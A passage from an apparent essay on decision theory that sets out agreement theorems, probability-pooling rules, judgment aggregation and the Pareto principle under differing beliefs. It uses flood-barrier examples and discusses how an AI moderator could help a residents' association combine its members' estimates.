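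To prove this, Aaronson squared each person's estimate and averaged the result over all the situations they might be in. As long as the two are likely to disagree, each message raises the larger of these averages by more than *δε*². Since neither average can exceed one, this can happen only a limited number of times. He also showed that people can send two-bit messages meaning "high", "medium" or "low" instead of exact numbers, although the proven bound is then about 3,000 times larger. Critch and Krueger cite the result as 1/*ε*² bits, which is right only if *δ* is fixed.

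Human arguments rarely follow Aaronson's model. In the model, if Alice has just told Bob that she puts the chance of something at 90 percent, she should expect his next estimate to be 90 percent on average, even if he has just said 5 percent. Aaronson's method for imitating such ideal reasoners with limited computing power is also impractical, because its running time grows exponentially with 1/(*δ*³*ε*⁶).

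Aaronson concluded that the length of the conversation is not the main obstacle to agreement, which leaves different priors as a possible obstacle. He questioned whether people's priors can really differ. If Ada and Ben have different priors because of their different childhoods, then they had the same prior before that, and their childhoods are just evidence. Far enough back, only their genes differ, and it is hard to see why Ada should trust a hunch she would not have had with different genes.

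### When priors differ

*Almost Common Priors* (Hellman, 2013) shows how much of Aumann's theorem still holds without a shared prior. Many priors are consistent with what Ada believes now and would believe on other evidence, and the same is true of Ben. Hellman takes the closest pair, one prior for each person. For two people, the distance between them is the largest gap in the probabilities they give to any event. If this distance is 0.15, posteriors that are common knowledge can differ by at most 15 percentage points. Ada's 30 percent and Ben's 10 percent are 20 points apart, so they could not both be common knowledge.

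These priors need not be the ones people started with. In one of Hellman's examples, two people begin with different priors, but after each receives some information, their beliefs are the same as if they had shared a prior, so they can't knowingly disagree. New information never increases the distance. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) relaxes Aumann's other main condition and gives a limit on how far posteriors can differ when they are only approximately common knowledge. A system can't easily measure any of these quantities in real people. Critch and Krueger suggest looking for a version of Hellman's bound that a program could compute.

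### Finding the premise behind a disagreement

A system can improve on passing estimates back and forth by asking for the evidence behind them. In a variation on the coin example, suppose one person has seen three heads and a tail, and another has seen a single tail. Their estimates are again 2/3 and 1/3, which average to 1/2, but the five tosses together support an estimate of 4/7, or 57 percent.

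The system can also break a claim into parts. Suppose Ada and Ben agree that the river has a 60 percent chance of reaching a dangerous height within ten years. Ada thinks the bank would then have a one in two chance of giving way, which gives her 30 percent overall. Ben thinks the chance is one in six, which gives him 10 percent. They disagree only about the bank, so a survey of it would help them, while more rainfall data would not. If the survey shows that the bank has a 42 percent chance of giving way, both should move to about 25 percent.

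A moderating system could work like this:

1. Each member privately gives a probability and the main reasons for it.
2. The system splits the claim into parts and asks for a probability for each part.
3. It swaps members' answers one part at a time to find the difference that matters most.
4. It shares the evidence on that part and names the source, so that nobody mistakes one report for two.
5. Members privately give new estimates.

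Critch and Krueger imagine that such a service could also detect when a conflict of interest may be affecting someone's estimate of a risk, and ask that person to reflect on it or recommend that they step aside. Groups should be careful with this, because a moderator that can have members removed over their beliefs is very powerful.

Finding the source of a disagreement doesn't always resolve it. For "Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk" (2024), Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who were either worried or sceptical about the risk that AI would cause human extinction. After eight weeks, the two camps' estimates had barely converged. The participants looked for questions about the near future whose answers would change their minds, but expected even the best one to close only a small part of the gap.

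### Tests of AI help with factual disputes

In "AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims" (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues asked people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Some followed a debate between two AI systems that argued opposite sides, while others consulted a single AI adviser. Judgments were about 10 percent more accurate with the debate. Debate improved accuracy by about 15 percent among people with mainstream views and about 5 percent among sceptics, so it may be less helpful to people with more mistaken beliefs.

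Another test used Community Notes, the feature of the social network X that adds users' corrections to misleading posts if people who usually disagree find the corrections helpful. In "Supernotes" (2025), Soham De, Michiel Bakker and colleagues had a language model merge existing notes into new ones and select the drafts that a varied group of raters would probably find helpful. Participants preferred the new notes to the best existing ones 75 percent of the time. This shows that AI can write corrections people like, but not that the corrections change their beliefs.

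Factual claims can also mislead people. "The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI" (Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people. The models were more persuasive when they put more factual claims into a conversation, but the techniques that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A moderator for the street should therefore link each claim to a document that residents can open.

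The 2026 trial by Li and colleagues comes closer to testing moderation, but it tracked policy opinions, not the accuracy of factual beliefs. We still lack good evidence on whether an AI moderator helps a group like the association reach a better estimate.

### Agreement without truth

Critch and Krueger fear that moderation could lead to shared delusion. This would be a case of groupthink, in which members adjust their beliefs to fit the group. The agreement theorems do not prevent this, because they concern whether people agree, not whether they are right.

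People can agree on a probability without using everything they know between them. Suppose a street floods if exactly one of two sluice gates is open, and each gate is equally likely to be open or closed. Ada knows the position of one gate and Ben knows the position of the other. Both put the chance of a flood at 50 percent, and they would learn nothing by repeating this figure to each other. Yet together they know enough to tell whether the street will flood. A system that asks for their evidence would find the answer, which it would miss if it only sought agreement.

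Rafael Frongillo, Eric Neyman and Bo Waggoner showed in "Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals" (2021) that people who nearly agree are also close to the estimate they would reach with all the evidence, if each piece of evidence is worth less to someone who already has the other. The two gates violate this condition because knowing about one is useless without knowing about the other.

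Experiments with people give the objection some support. In "How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect" (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues found that people who saw others' answers to factual questions gave more similar answers, but the group did not become more accurate. In "Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds" (2017), Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola found that the average estimate did improve when everyone had equal influence, but that a highly connected person could pull the group towards their own error.

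An AI system that talks to every member is as well connected as anyone can be. This is a good reason for it to collect private estimates first, keep them on record, and pass on members' evidence instead of its own opinion.

### Three ways to pool probabilities

Suppose that after a week of rain, two flood wardens have shared what they know and still disagree. One puts the chance of a flood this weekend at 90 percent and the other at 50 percent. There are three standard ways to combine their estimates:

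- *Linear pooling* takes a weighted average of the probabilities. With equal weights, the result is 70 percent.
- *Geometric pooling* raises each member's probability for an outcome to the power of that member's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales them so that the probabilities of all outcomes add up to one. For a yes-or-no question, it is easier to use *odds*, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. The wardens' odds are 9 and 1. With equal weights, the group's odds are √(9 × 1) = 3, or 75 percent.
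- *Multiplicative pooling* multiplies the odds without taking a root, then divides by the prior odds so that the group counts its prior only once. For *n* members, it divides by the prior odds *n* − 1 times. If both wardens started from a prior of 50 percent, the group's odds are 9 × 1 = 9, or 90 percent.

A gauge upstream then gives a reading that is four times as likely if a flood is coming as if it is not. This evidence multiplies anyone's odds by four, so the wardens move to 97.3 and 80 percent. The system could pool these new estimates, or it could update the figure it had already pooled:

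| Pooling rule | Before the reading | Members update, then pool | Pool, then update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 70% | 88.6% | 90.3% |
| Geometric | 75% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| Multiplicative | 90% | 99.3% | 97.3% |

Only geometric pooling gives the same answer both ways. A rule with this property is *externally Bayesian*.

### What each rule preserves

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a theorem, proved by János Aczél and Carl Wagner and by Kevin McConway, that singles out linear pooling. It applies when there are at least three possible outcomes, and it sets four conditions:

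- The rule works for any coherent probabilities that members might have.
- The group's probabilities are coherent too.
- If every member gives a statement zero probability, so does the group.
- The group's probability for a statement depends only on the members' probabilities for that statement. This condition is called independence.

Linear pooling is the only rule that meets all four. *Consensus in Motion* (2025) proves a similar result for a wider range of situations, in which the group considers only some of the statements that can be built from the possible outcomes.

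Geometric pooling violates independence, which can produce odd results. Suppose Ada gives a serious flood 50 percent, a minor flood 40 percent and no flood 10 percent, while Ben gives them 50, 10 and 40 percent. Both put a serious flood at 50 percent, but the geometric pool puts it at 56 percent. Because they disagree about the other two outcomes, the geometric mean for each of those is only 20 percent. The three means therefore sum to 90 percent, and rescaling them to sum to 100 percent raises the probability of a serious flood.

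According to a theorem in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022), geometric pooling is the only externally Bayesian rule that meets two further conditions. First, when all members have the same probabilities, the group must adopt them. Second, before rescaling, the group's figure for an outcome may depend only on that outcome and the members' probabilities for it. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) adds that the weights must sum to one.

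Linear pooling can also make two events look related when every member considers them independent. Suppose Ada gives high water and a pump failure an 80 percent chance each, and Ben gives each a 20 percent chance. Both consider the events independent, so Ada gives the combination a 64 percent chance and Ben gives it 4 percent. The average is 34 percent. But the pool gives each event a 50 percent chance, so if they were independent, the combination would have only a 25 percent chance. A group that used the pool to plan for emergencies would believe that pumps are more likely to fail when the water is high, although neither member thinks so.

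People's probabilities may not add up to one. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) notes that linear pooling usually carries such mistakes into the group's probabilities, whereas geometric pooling removes them when it rescales the probabilities. A system could instead point out the mistake and ask the member to correct it.

It may also be fine for a pooling rule to give different answers depending on whether people update before or after pooling, as Yang (2024) argues in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*. In his example, Alice thinks there is a 90 percent chance of no epidemic and a 10 percent chance of a mild one, while Bob is certain there will be a severe one. When they learn that there is an epidemic, Alice becomes certain that it is mild, and Bob still thinks it is severe. Someone who saw only these new beliefs might weight them equally, but someone who knew the earlier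 beliefs would trust Alice less, because she had thought an epidemic unlikely. Averaging their original beliefs and then updating gives a 91 percent chance that the epidemic is severe.

The same thing happens with the wardens. The warden who said 90 percent had given the gauge reading a higher probability than her colleague. Updating the linear pool therefore raises her weight from 50 to about 60 percent, which accounts for the difference between 88.6 and 90.3 percent. Yang proposes a weaker condition, which requires the order of pooling and updating not to matter only when members had agreed on the probability of each outcome that the evidence rules out. With some further assumptions, this condition supports linear pooling. If the order must never matter, only dictatorship meets his conditions, and the group always adopts one member's beliefs. Geometric pooling avoids this result because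 it violates his requirement that the group follow any preference that all members' beliefs support.

### Shared and private evidence

Suppose the historical record puts the chance of a flood at 10 percent, and Ada and Carla each raised her estimate from there to 30 percent. If both relied on the same newspaper article, the group has one piece of evidence and should stay at 30 percent. If Ada studied the bank and Carla studied the rainfall, and their findings are independent given whether a flood will come, the group should count both findings. Each multiplies the odds by about 3.9, so together they raise the probability from 10 to 62 percent, far above either woman's estimate.

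Multiplicative pooling gives 62 percent in both cases. That is right if the evidence was private, but too high if the members read the same article, because the rule counts it twice. Linear and geometric pooling give 30 percent in both cases, which is right for the shared article and too low for separate findings. *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) credits Franz Dietrich and Christian List with showing that shared information supports geometric pooling and private information supports multiplicative pooling. Under multiplicative pooling, if one member learns something privately, the group gets the same result whether that member updates before pooling or the group updates afterwards.

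Most groups have both shared and private evidence. If the article doubled the odds for Ada and Carla, and private findings account for the rest of the change in their estimates, the correct figure is about 45 percent. None of the three rules gives this result, but a system can calculate it if it knows where the estimates came from and counts each piece of evidence once. If it knows only the numbers, it can move the average further from 50 percent to allow for private evidence. "Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme" (2014), by Jonathan Baron and colleagues, explains why this often helps. In the flood example, however, this adjustment would lower the estimate, because it moves the average away from 50 percent instead of away from the low base rate.

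### Yes-or-no judgements

Many groups vote on facts instead of giving probabilities. Suppose three engineers advise the association and agree that it should build the flood barrier only if a serious flood is likely and the barrier would hold.

| | A serious flood is likely | The barrier would hold | The association should build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Omar | No | Yes | No |
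| Rosa | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each engineer is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. This is the *discursive dilemma*.

In 2002, Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no voting rule that meets four conditions can always avoid such problems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the rule must work for all consistent and complete individual judgements, return consistent and complete group judgements, treat all members alike, and treat all statements alike. The fourth condition means that if the same people accept two statements, the group must accept both or neither. The theorem covers any group that votes on two independent premises and on whether both are true.

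Groups usually respond by giving up the fourth condition or by leaving some questions open. In a *premise-based* vote, members decide each premise by majority and derive the conclusion from the results, so the association builds. In a *conclusion-based* vote, members vote only on whether to build, so the association does not build. The group can also accept a statement only if more than two thirds of its members do. This rule always gives consistent results here, but a group of these three engineers would accept nothing.

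Whether to vote on premises or conclusions depends partly on which is worse, rejecting the barrier when both premises are true or approving it when one is false. Suppose each engineer has an 80 percent chance of being right about each premise, independently of the others. If both premises are true, a premise-based vote approves the barrier 80 percent of the time and a conclusion-based vote 70 percent. If only one is true, a premise-based vote wrongly approves it 9 percent of the time and a conclusion-based vote 7 percent. A premise-based vote also gives the association reasons it can show to a planning authority, but under that method Omar could block the barrier by falsely claiming it would not hold.

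Using probabilities instead of yes-or-no judgments makes the problem smaller. Suppose the engineers put the chance of a flood at 80, 30 and 80 percent, and the chance that the barrier would hold at 90, 90 and 30 percent. If each engineer treats the two as independent, their average probability that both are true is 41 percent. Multiplying the two group averages gives 44 percent. The two results still differ, but by three percentage points rather than as a yes and a no.

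### Weighting members by track record

Equal weights are a natural default, but some members may forecast better than others. A common measure of forecast accuracy is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 30 percent scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it does not.

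Giving more weight to people with better track records can make pooled judgments more accurate. In "Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment" (2017), Abigail Colson and Roger Cooke studied 33 expert panels whose members had answered test questions. Weighting experts by their performance on some of the questions generally gave better results on the rest than weighting them equally. In "Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds" (2017), Pavel Atanasov and colleagues found that pooled forecasts of political events were more accurate than prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes. The pooling method gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and corrected the average for bias.

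It takes a long time to tell skill from luck in forecasting. Suppose the river passes a certain mark in 30 percent of months, Ada always forecasts 30 percent, and Ben always forecasts 10 percent. Ada's Brier score will be better by 0.04 on average. If the months are independent, her expected lead takes about 84 months, or seven years, to reach twice the typical effect of chance. A new group should therefore give its members' forecasts equal weight at first and change the weights slowly.

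Accuracy on one kind of question may also be a poor guide to accuracy on another. "Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament" (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) followed up forecasts that experts and skilled amateurs had made in 2022. It found no clear link between people's accuracy on the questions that had since been settled and their estimates of the risk of human extinction, so their records could not show which side to trust about that risk. Similarly, a good record of forecasting monthly river levels might not help in judging someone's forecast of a flood that comes once in a generation. Weighting forecasts also gives members new reasons to misreport, and paying for accurate forecasts raises similar incentive problems.

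### Combining human and AI forecasts

An AI system can also contribute its own forecast. In "Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd" (2024), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues compared 12 language models with 925 people on 31 questions and found no significant difference in accuracy between the two crowds. They then showed two of the models the median human forecast. The models' forecasts improved, but averaging the human and machine forecasts worked better.

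Those models are now obsolete, but later systems also work well in combination. "AIA Forecaster" (2025), by Rohan Alur and colleagues, describes a system that searches the news, reconciles several AI forecasts and corrects for known biases. It matched expert human forecasters on a standard benchmark. It did worse than the market on a harder set of questions from prediction markets, but combining its forecasts with the market's did better than the market alone. A less accurate forecaster can therefore improve a pool if it has different information or makes different mistakes.

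People can also consult an AI system before they make their own forecasts. In "AI-Augmented Predictions" (2025), Schoenegger and colleagues gave people a language model assistant, which improved their accuracy by roughly a quarter compared with a control group that used a weaker model. An assistant told to be overconfident and ignore base rates also helped, so the benefit did not depend entirely on good advice. But if all the residents consult the same assistant, their estimates share evidence, and a system that pools them as if they were independent will be too confident.

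Adding models helps less than adding people with separate evidence. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in "Correlated Errors in Large Language Models" (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If ten models were equally accurate and the correlation between their errors was 0.6, their average would be only as reliable as that of about 1.6 independent models. So the association should not give ten models ten times the weight of a resident. It could pool the models first and give the result a single weight, then adjust that weight as the models build a track record.

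Pooling gives the group an estimate to plan with, but it does not change what members believe. Even when the pooled estimate favours the barrier, the barrier is still a bad deal by Ben's own estimate. The system should report the individual estimates next to the pooled one, so that nobody assumes everyone accepts the average.

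## When members agree on an option for opposite reasons

Members who each rely on their own estimate of a risk may all support the same plan for contradictory reasons, even though no single estimate would make the plan good for everyone. A system that searches for agreement would count such a plan as a success.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The Pareto principle, one of Arrow's conditions, requires a group to follow its members whenever they all prefer the same option. In 1955, John Harsanyi showed how much follows from a version of this principle when everyone agrees on the probabilities. As Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler explain in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (2004), he assumed that each member ranks options by expected utility, that the group does so too, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. The group's utility for any outcome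 must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities:

*U* = *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ,

apart from a constant that makes no difference to any choice. If the group must also follow its members whenever they all prefer something, none of the weights needs to be negative.

If the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, its expected utility can depend only on theirs. When a coin toss decides between two plans, each member's expected utility is the average of their expected utilities for the two plans, and the group's is likewise the average of its own. The formula for getting the group's expected utility from the members' must always preserve these averages, so it has to be a weighted sum plus a constant.

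For example, after the hydrologist's survey, Ada, Ben and Carla all put the chance of a flood at 25 percent. At that chance, building the barrier is worth 5 points more to each owner than not building it, and 27.5 points less to Carla. A group that meets Harsanyi's conditions and gives both owners the same weight will build only if each owner's points count for more than 2.75 times Carla's. The theorem does not determine the weights, so someone still has to choose them.

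### What goes wrong when beliefs differ

Now suppose nobody has surveyed the river. Ben puts the chance of a flood at 10 percent, and a neighbour called Ana puts it at 90 percent. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser (1979) and Philippe Mongin (1995) found that Harsanyi's result does not hold for groups whose members disagree about probabilities like this. If a group must have one utility function and one set of probabilities, and must follow every unanimous preference, it can give weight only to members whose beliefs match its own. When everyone's beliefs differ, it can give weight to at most one member, who is in effect a dictator.

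A simplified version of Nakamura's proof in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2026) shows why. It assumes that, for each member, some choice between outcomes matters to that member alone.

1. Choices without any uncertainty do not depend on beliefs, so the group's utility must still be a weighted sum. Suppose Ana and Ben both have positive weights.
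2. The group needs its own probability of a flood. Suppose it uses 50 percent.
3. Offer the group a bet on something that only Ana cares about, such as the size of her garden. She gains 3 points if there is a flood and loses 7 if there is not. By her own estimate, she expects to gain 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 7 = 2 points. Ben is indifferent.
4. Ana is in favour and nobody is against, so the Pareto principle requires the group to find the bet at least as good as no bet. But at 50 percent, the group expects Ana to lose 2 points and Ben to lose nothing, so it must prefer no bet.

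Changing the group's probability doesn't remove the contradiction. Any probability the group uses will differ from Ana's or Ben's, and someone can design a similar bet for the member whose probability differs from the group's. The contradiction disappears only if that member's weight is zero.

Giving the group a single belief has a real drawback in this proof, because the group overrules Ana on a matter that affects only her. The best-known objection to the Pareto principle concerns a different kind of case, in which members' interests conflict, as in a bet, and they agree only because their beliefs are opposed.

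### Spurious unanimity

Suppose a contractor proposes a short barrier that would end on Ben's land. Ana would pay for it, including rent to Ben for the land. In a flood, the barrier would turn the water away from Ana's house and onto Ben's. The table shows what each would gain or lose compared with not building, on a scale where a point means as much to Ana as to Ben.

| | If a flood comes | If no flood comes | Believed chance of flood | Expected gain by own belief |
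|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +1 | −3 | 90% | +0.6 |
| Ben | −3 | +1 | 10% | +0.6 |
| Total | −2 | −2 | | |

Ana votes to build the barrier because she expects a flood and wants protection, while Ben votes for it because he expects no flood and wants the rent. They agree even though the barrier only moves the damage from one house to the other and uses 2 points' worth of concrete.

Economists can judge a plan *ex ante*, by each member's own beliefs before anyone knows what will happen, or *ex post*, once everyone knows. The barrier is better for both members ex ante, but ex post one of them will be worse off and will have lost more than the other gained.

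If Ana and Ben shared a probability *p* of a flood, Ana would expect *p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3, which is positive only if *p* is above 75 percent. Ben would expect 1 − 4*p*, which is positive only if *p* is below 25 percent. No shared probability makes both expectations positive. Mongin used the term *spurious unanimity* for this kind of agreement, which arises only because the members' opposed beliefs and opposed aims cancel out.

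Gilboa and colleagues illustrate agreement for opposite reasons with a duel. Each of two gentlemen values winning at 1, calling off the duel at 0 and dying at −5, so each prefers to fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is better than five in six. Both prefer to fight, but they can't both be right about their chances. Under the Pareto principle, society should still rank the duel above no duel, because both men do. Gilboa and colleagues argue only that society can't use the men's agreement to justify the duel, not that society should stop it.

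### Following unanimity only when beliefs agree

The 2004 paper's remedy is to apply the Pareto principle only to options whose outcomes have probabilities that all the members agree on. Its main theorem concerns the condition that a group is indifferent between two such options whenever all its members are. A group meets this condition if and only if its utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted sum of the members' probabilities. The result about probabilities is surprising because the condition covers only choices where the members' relevant beliefs already agree, yet it implies linear pooling of all their beliefs, including those that differ.

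The proof starts with an event that every member considers 50 percent likely. Every member is therefore indifferent between getting some prize if the event happens and getting it if the event does not. The group must be indifferent too, so it also considers the event 50 percent likely. If we can divide events into parts as small as we like, this is enough to show that the group's probabilities are a weighted sum of the members' probabilities.

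The weights on beliefs can differ from the weights on utilities, so a group can defer to a hydrologist about the river without giving her preferences extra weight. With equal weights on utilities, the group rejects Ana and Ben's barrier whatever it believes about floods, because the total is −2 either way. Unequal weights can reverse this, as when the group adopts Ana's 90 percent, counts her points at more than 4.3 times Ben's, and therefore builds the barrier. The theorem allows a dictator, although further conditions can rule one out.

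Gilboa and colleagues also had a political motive. If it were impossible to combine everyone's beliefs and aims, a governing party might feel justified in representing only its own voters. They argue that the impossibility results don't justify this, because those results depend on treating spurious agreement as binding.

Members can also agree on a probability by accident. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) objects that the restricted principle can then commit the group to a preference that every member would give up after sharing what they know. In the earlier example of a street that floods if exactly one of two sluice gates is open, Ada and Ben both put the chance of a flood at 50 percent, so the group has to do the same. But if Ada is certain that the first gate is open, and Ben is certain that the second is closed, their combined beliefs imply that the street will flood. The objection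 is persuasive for an AI system, which can compare what each member has ruled out before it averages anything.

Franz Dietrich's "Fully Bayesian Aggregation" (2021) also combines utilities in a weighted sum, but it pools beliefs geometrically, so updating before pooling gives the same result as updating after. For Ana and Ben, both kinds of pooling give 50 percent. For the two flood wardens, linear pooling gave 70 percent and geometric pooling gave 75. If evacuating the street is worthwhile only above 72 percent, the wardens would evacuate it only under geometric pooling.

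Dietrich's rule can violate even the restricted Pareto principle. In the earlier example, Ada and Ben both gave a serious flood a 50 percent chance but disagreed about a minor one, and geometric pooling gave a serious flood 56 percent. The group would then prefer a prize it wins if there is a serious flood to the same prize if there isn't, although both members are indifferent. The rule also relies on the requirement that the order of updating and pooling never matter, and Yang rejects that requirement.

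### Rejecting bets, or rejecting waste

The restricted principle does not apply to options whose probabilities are in dispute, so it leaves out some good deals. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler describe one in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (2014). Agnes has an idea for a company that she thinks has a 90 percent chance of success, but she doesn't want to risk her own money. Barry thinks the chance is only 30 percent, but he can afford the risk and would invest in return for half the profit. The deal doesn't depend on their disagreement, because both would still want it if Barry came to share Agnes's estimate.

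The paper's *no-betting Pareto* criterion has two requirements. Everyone the change affects must prefer it given their own beliefs, and there must be at least one belief that would make them all prefer the change if they shared that belief. The company meets both requirements, but Ana and Ben's barrier meets only the first.

Gilboa and colleagues proved that a change meets the second requirement exactly when, for every way of weighting the affected members, their weighted total rises in at least one possible event. If a change fails the requirement, a system can explain why by showing the members a set of weights under which the total doesn't rise in any event. Equal weights are one such set for the barrier, since the total falls by 2 with or without a flood.

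They also proved that when people accept a trade in money that fails the test, they reveal enough about their beliefs for an outsider to profit from them. From Ana's and Ben's votes, a bookmaker who knows what is at stake for them can infer that Ana puts the chance of a flood above 75 percent and Ben puts it below 25. He can offer each of them an even bet of £100, Ana on a flood and Ben against it, and charge each a £10 fee. If they judge small bets by their average payoff, each expects to gain at least £40 after the fee. The bookmaker passes the loser's stake to the winner and keeps the £20 in fees.

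The criterion lets people take risks that affect only themselves. The bet on Ana's garden passes because Ana is the only person affected and her belief supports it. A group that averages its members' beliefs would refuse the bet.

But the no-betting criterion can only confirm or reject a change that everyone already wants. If Ana and Ben had signed the contract last year, the criterion would give them no reason to cancel it, because neither wants to. It also can't rank all the options when a group has to choose one for everybody. Gilboa and colleagues accept this, and treat averaging beliefs and utilities as the natural approach to collective decisions such as whether to use nuclear power.

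Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, propose a standard that the signed contract would fail. They start with a bet between two economists, Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson, about the filling of a pillow. Joe was 90 percent sure it was natural, and Bob was 90 percent sure it was not. They had to cut the pillow open to find out. The loser would pay the winner $100, and the winner would spend $50 replacing the pillow. Each expected to come out $35 ahead. But whatever the filling was, the bet would only transfer $100 from one man to the other and destroy a good pillow.

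Their *belief-neutral* criterion accepts every weighted average of the members' beliefs as reasonable. It has two versions:

- In the first, one option is worse than another if its total expected utility is lower under every reasonable belief.
- In the second, an option is inefficient if, under every reasonable belief, some alternative would make at least one person better off and nobody worse off. The alternative can differ from belief to belief. If Joe is right about the odds, for instance, Bob could simply hand him $80, the amount the bet would transfer on average, and they could keep the pillow.

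Ana and Ben's barrier fails both versions of the criterion, as long as they can pay each other. But the criterion often gives no answer. In a variation by Brunnermeier and colleagues, Bob thinks the pillow is probably poisonous, so removing it would bring a public benefit of $100. The bet is then worthwhile under Bob's belief but not under Joe's. The original dispute between Ada and Ben is similar, because the point at which building starts to pay for an owner lies between their two estimates. If the rule leaves such cases open, the association gets no decision, though its members correctly learn that the decision depends on the river.

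The two criteria also have different motivations. The no-betting paper assumes that everyone is fully rational and still finds trades based on opposed beliefs unconvincing. Brunnermeier and colleagues assume that the planner is sure some members have distorted beliefs, perhaps from overconfidence, but can't tell whose. They suggest asking people why they want a bet, since Joe and Bob might have thought the entertainment was worth a pillow. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) addresses which of the members' conflicting beliefs a planner should select if she worries they are misspecified.

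### Members who are unsure

So far, every member has had an exact probability. But many people would say only that the chance of a flood is, for example, between 10 and 40 percent. In one standard model, such people prefer one option to another only if it is better under every probability in their range, and otherwise they reserve judgement.

*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Eric Danan and colleagues, 2016) finds that if a group of this kind must follow every unanimous preference, its range has to lie inside the range of every member it gives any weight. If Ana's range is 60 to 95 percent and Ben's is 5 to 40, the ranges don't overlap, so the group must ignore either Ana or Ben. If Ana's range starts at 30 percent instead, the group can give both members weight and use a range within 30 to 40 percent.

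Overlapping probability ranges rule out spurious unanimity. If Ana and Ben each find a plan better under every probability in their own range, both find it better under any probability their ranges share. A system that asks members for honest ranges instead of single figures may therefore avoid some of these problems before it has to choose a rule.

Nakamura's own theorem, first circulated in August 2025, is less encouraging. It allows for members who find some probabilities more plausible than others. A member then considers a plan at least as good as the alternative if, for every probability *p*,

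(expected gain under *p*) + *c*(*p*) ≥ 0.

The allowance *c*(*p*) is zero for the probabilities the member finds most plausible and larger for less plausible ones. Such a group can follow every unanimous judgement and still take all its members into account only if they share at least one most plausible probability. Suppose Ada's most plausible figure is 25 percent and Ben's is 24 percent, and both find everything from 15 to 35 percent almost as plausible. The group has to ignore either Ada or Ben, even though their views are nearly the same.

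Small differences should do little harm in practice. If Ada's and Ben's estimates were exactly 25 and 24 percent and the group used a figure in between, it would sometimes overrule one of them on a bet like the one on Ana's garden. But with 10 points between the best and worst results, that person would have expected to gain at most 0.1 points from getting their way. So although the theorem shows that perfect respect for unanimity is impossible, a compromise need not be seriously unjust.

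The Pareto principle also doesn't cover agreement among people who have not made up their minds. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, from December 2025, studies a counterpart under which the group must not consider one option at least as good as another if no member does. This leads to spurious unanimity even when everyone has the same beliefs. Suppose Ana and Ben both think the chance of a flood could be anywhere from 20 to 80 percent. Ana would gain from the barrier if the chance were 80 percent, and Ben would if it were 20 percent, so neither is willing to say that doing without it is at least as good. Under the new principle, the group can't say so either, even though the barrier lowers their combined total by 2 points whether or not there is a flood.

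The paper proves that a group that follows this principle can count only one member's utilities or those of members who share a single exact probability. The remedy is to apply the principle only when members have the same aims for the outcomes at stake. The group's range must then reflect every combination of the members' probabilities, so a planner cannot choose a convenient one.

Suppose Ada and Ben would each gain 30 points from a flood wall if a flood came and lose 70 if it didn't, so the wall is worthwhile only if the chance of a flood is above 70 percent. Ada's range is 60 to 80 percent and Ben's is 20 to 30. Neither supports the wall, because neither range lies entirely above 70 percent. Danan and colleagues proposed a weaker form of the Pareto principle, which also applies only when aims agree. It would let the group adopt any belief between 20 and 80 percent, so the group could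 pick exactly 80 percent and build a wall that no member had endorsed. Under the new condition, the group's range must also include a figure between Ben's 30 and Ada's 60, so the group can't endorse the wall.

Members may also be unsure what they want. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) applies the same principle to people who agree on the probabilities but each consider several possible utility functions. Carla, for instance, may not know how much a rent increase would bother her. Here the principle does not lead to dictatorship, provided there are two outcomes that everyone ranks the same way under every utility function they consider. For each combination of the members' possible utility functions, the group's own set of possible utility functions must include some weighted sum of them. A system that is unsure what members want should therefore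 not settle too early on one guess about each person.

### Should the group respect the agreement anyway?

Ana and Ben are adults who understand the proposal, and both want it. If the system doesn't count their agreement, it overrules each of them about a risk to their own home without having established which of them is wrong. People can generally act on their own tastes without proving them correct, so a defender of ex ante agreement can ask why beliefs should be different.

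On one view, there is no deep difference between disagreeing in tastes and disagreeing in beliefs. In Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, utilities and probabilities both come from a person's choices, and we can read them as two parts of a mathematical description of those choices. The no-betting paper illustrates this with two trades that have identical equations. In the first, Alice prefers apples and Bob prefers bananas, so they swap fruit. In the second, Ann expects a high oil price and Bill expects a low one, so they bet.

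Gilboa and colleagues find this view coherent but unhelpful. We might ask an expert how warm Greenland will be in twenty years, but not whether we should like bananas. New evidence changes our probabilities but usually not our tastes. This describes well how people treat beliefs, but it does not by itself show that anyone may overrule those beliefs.

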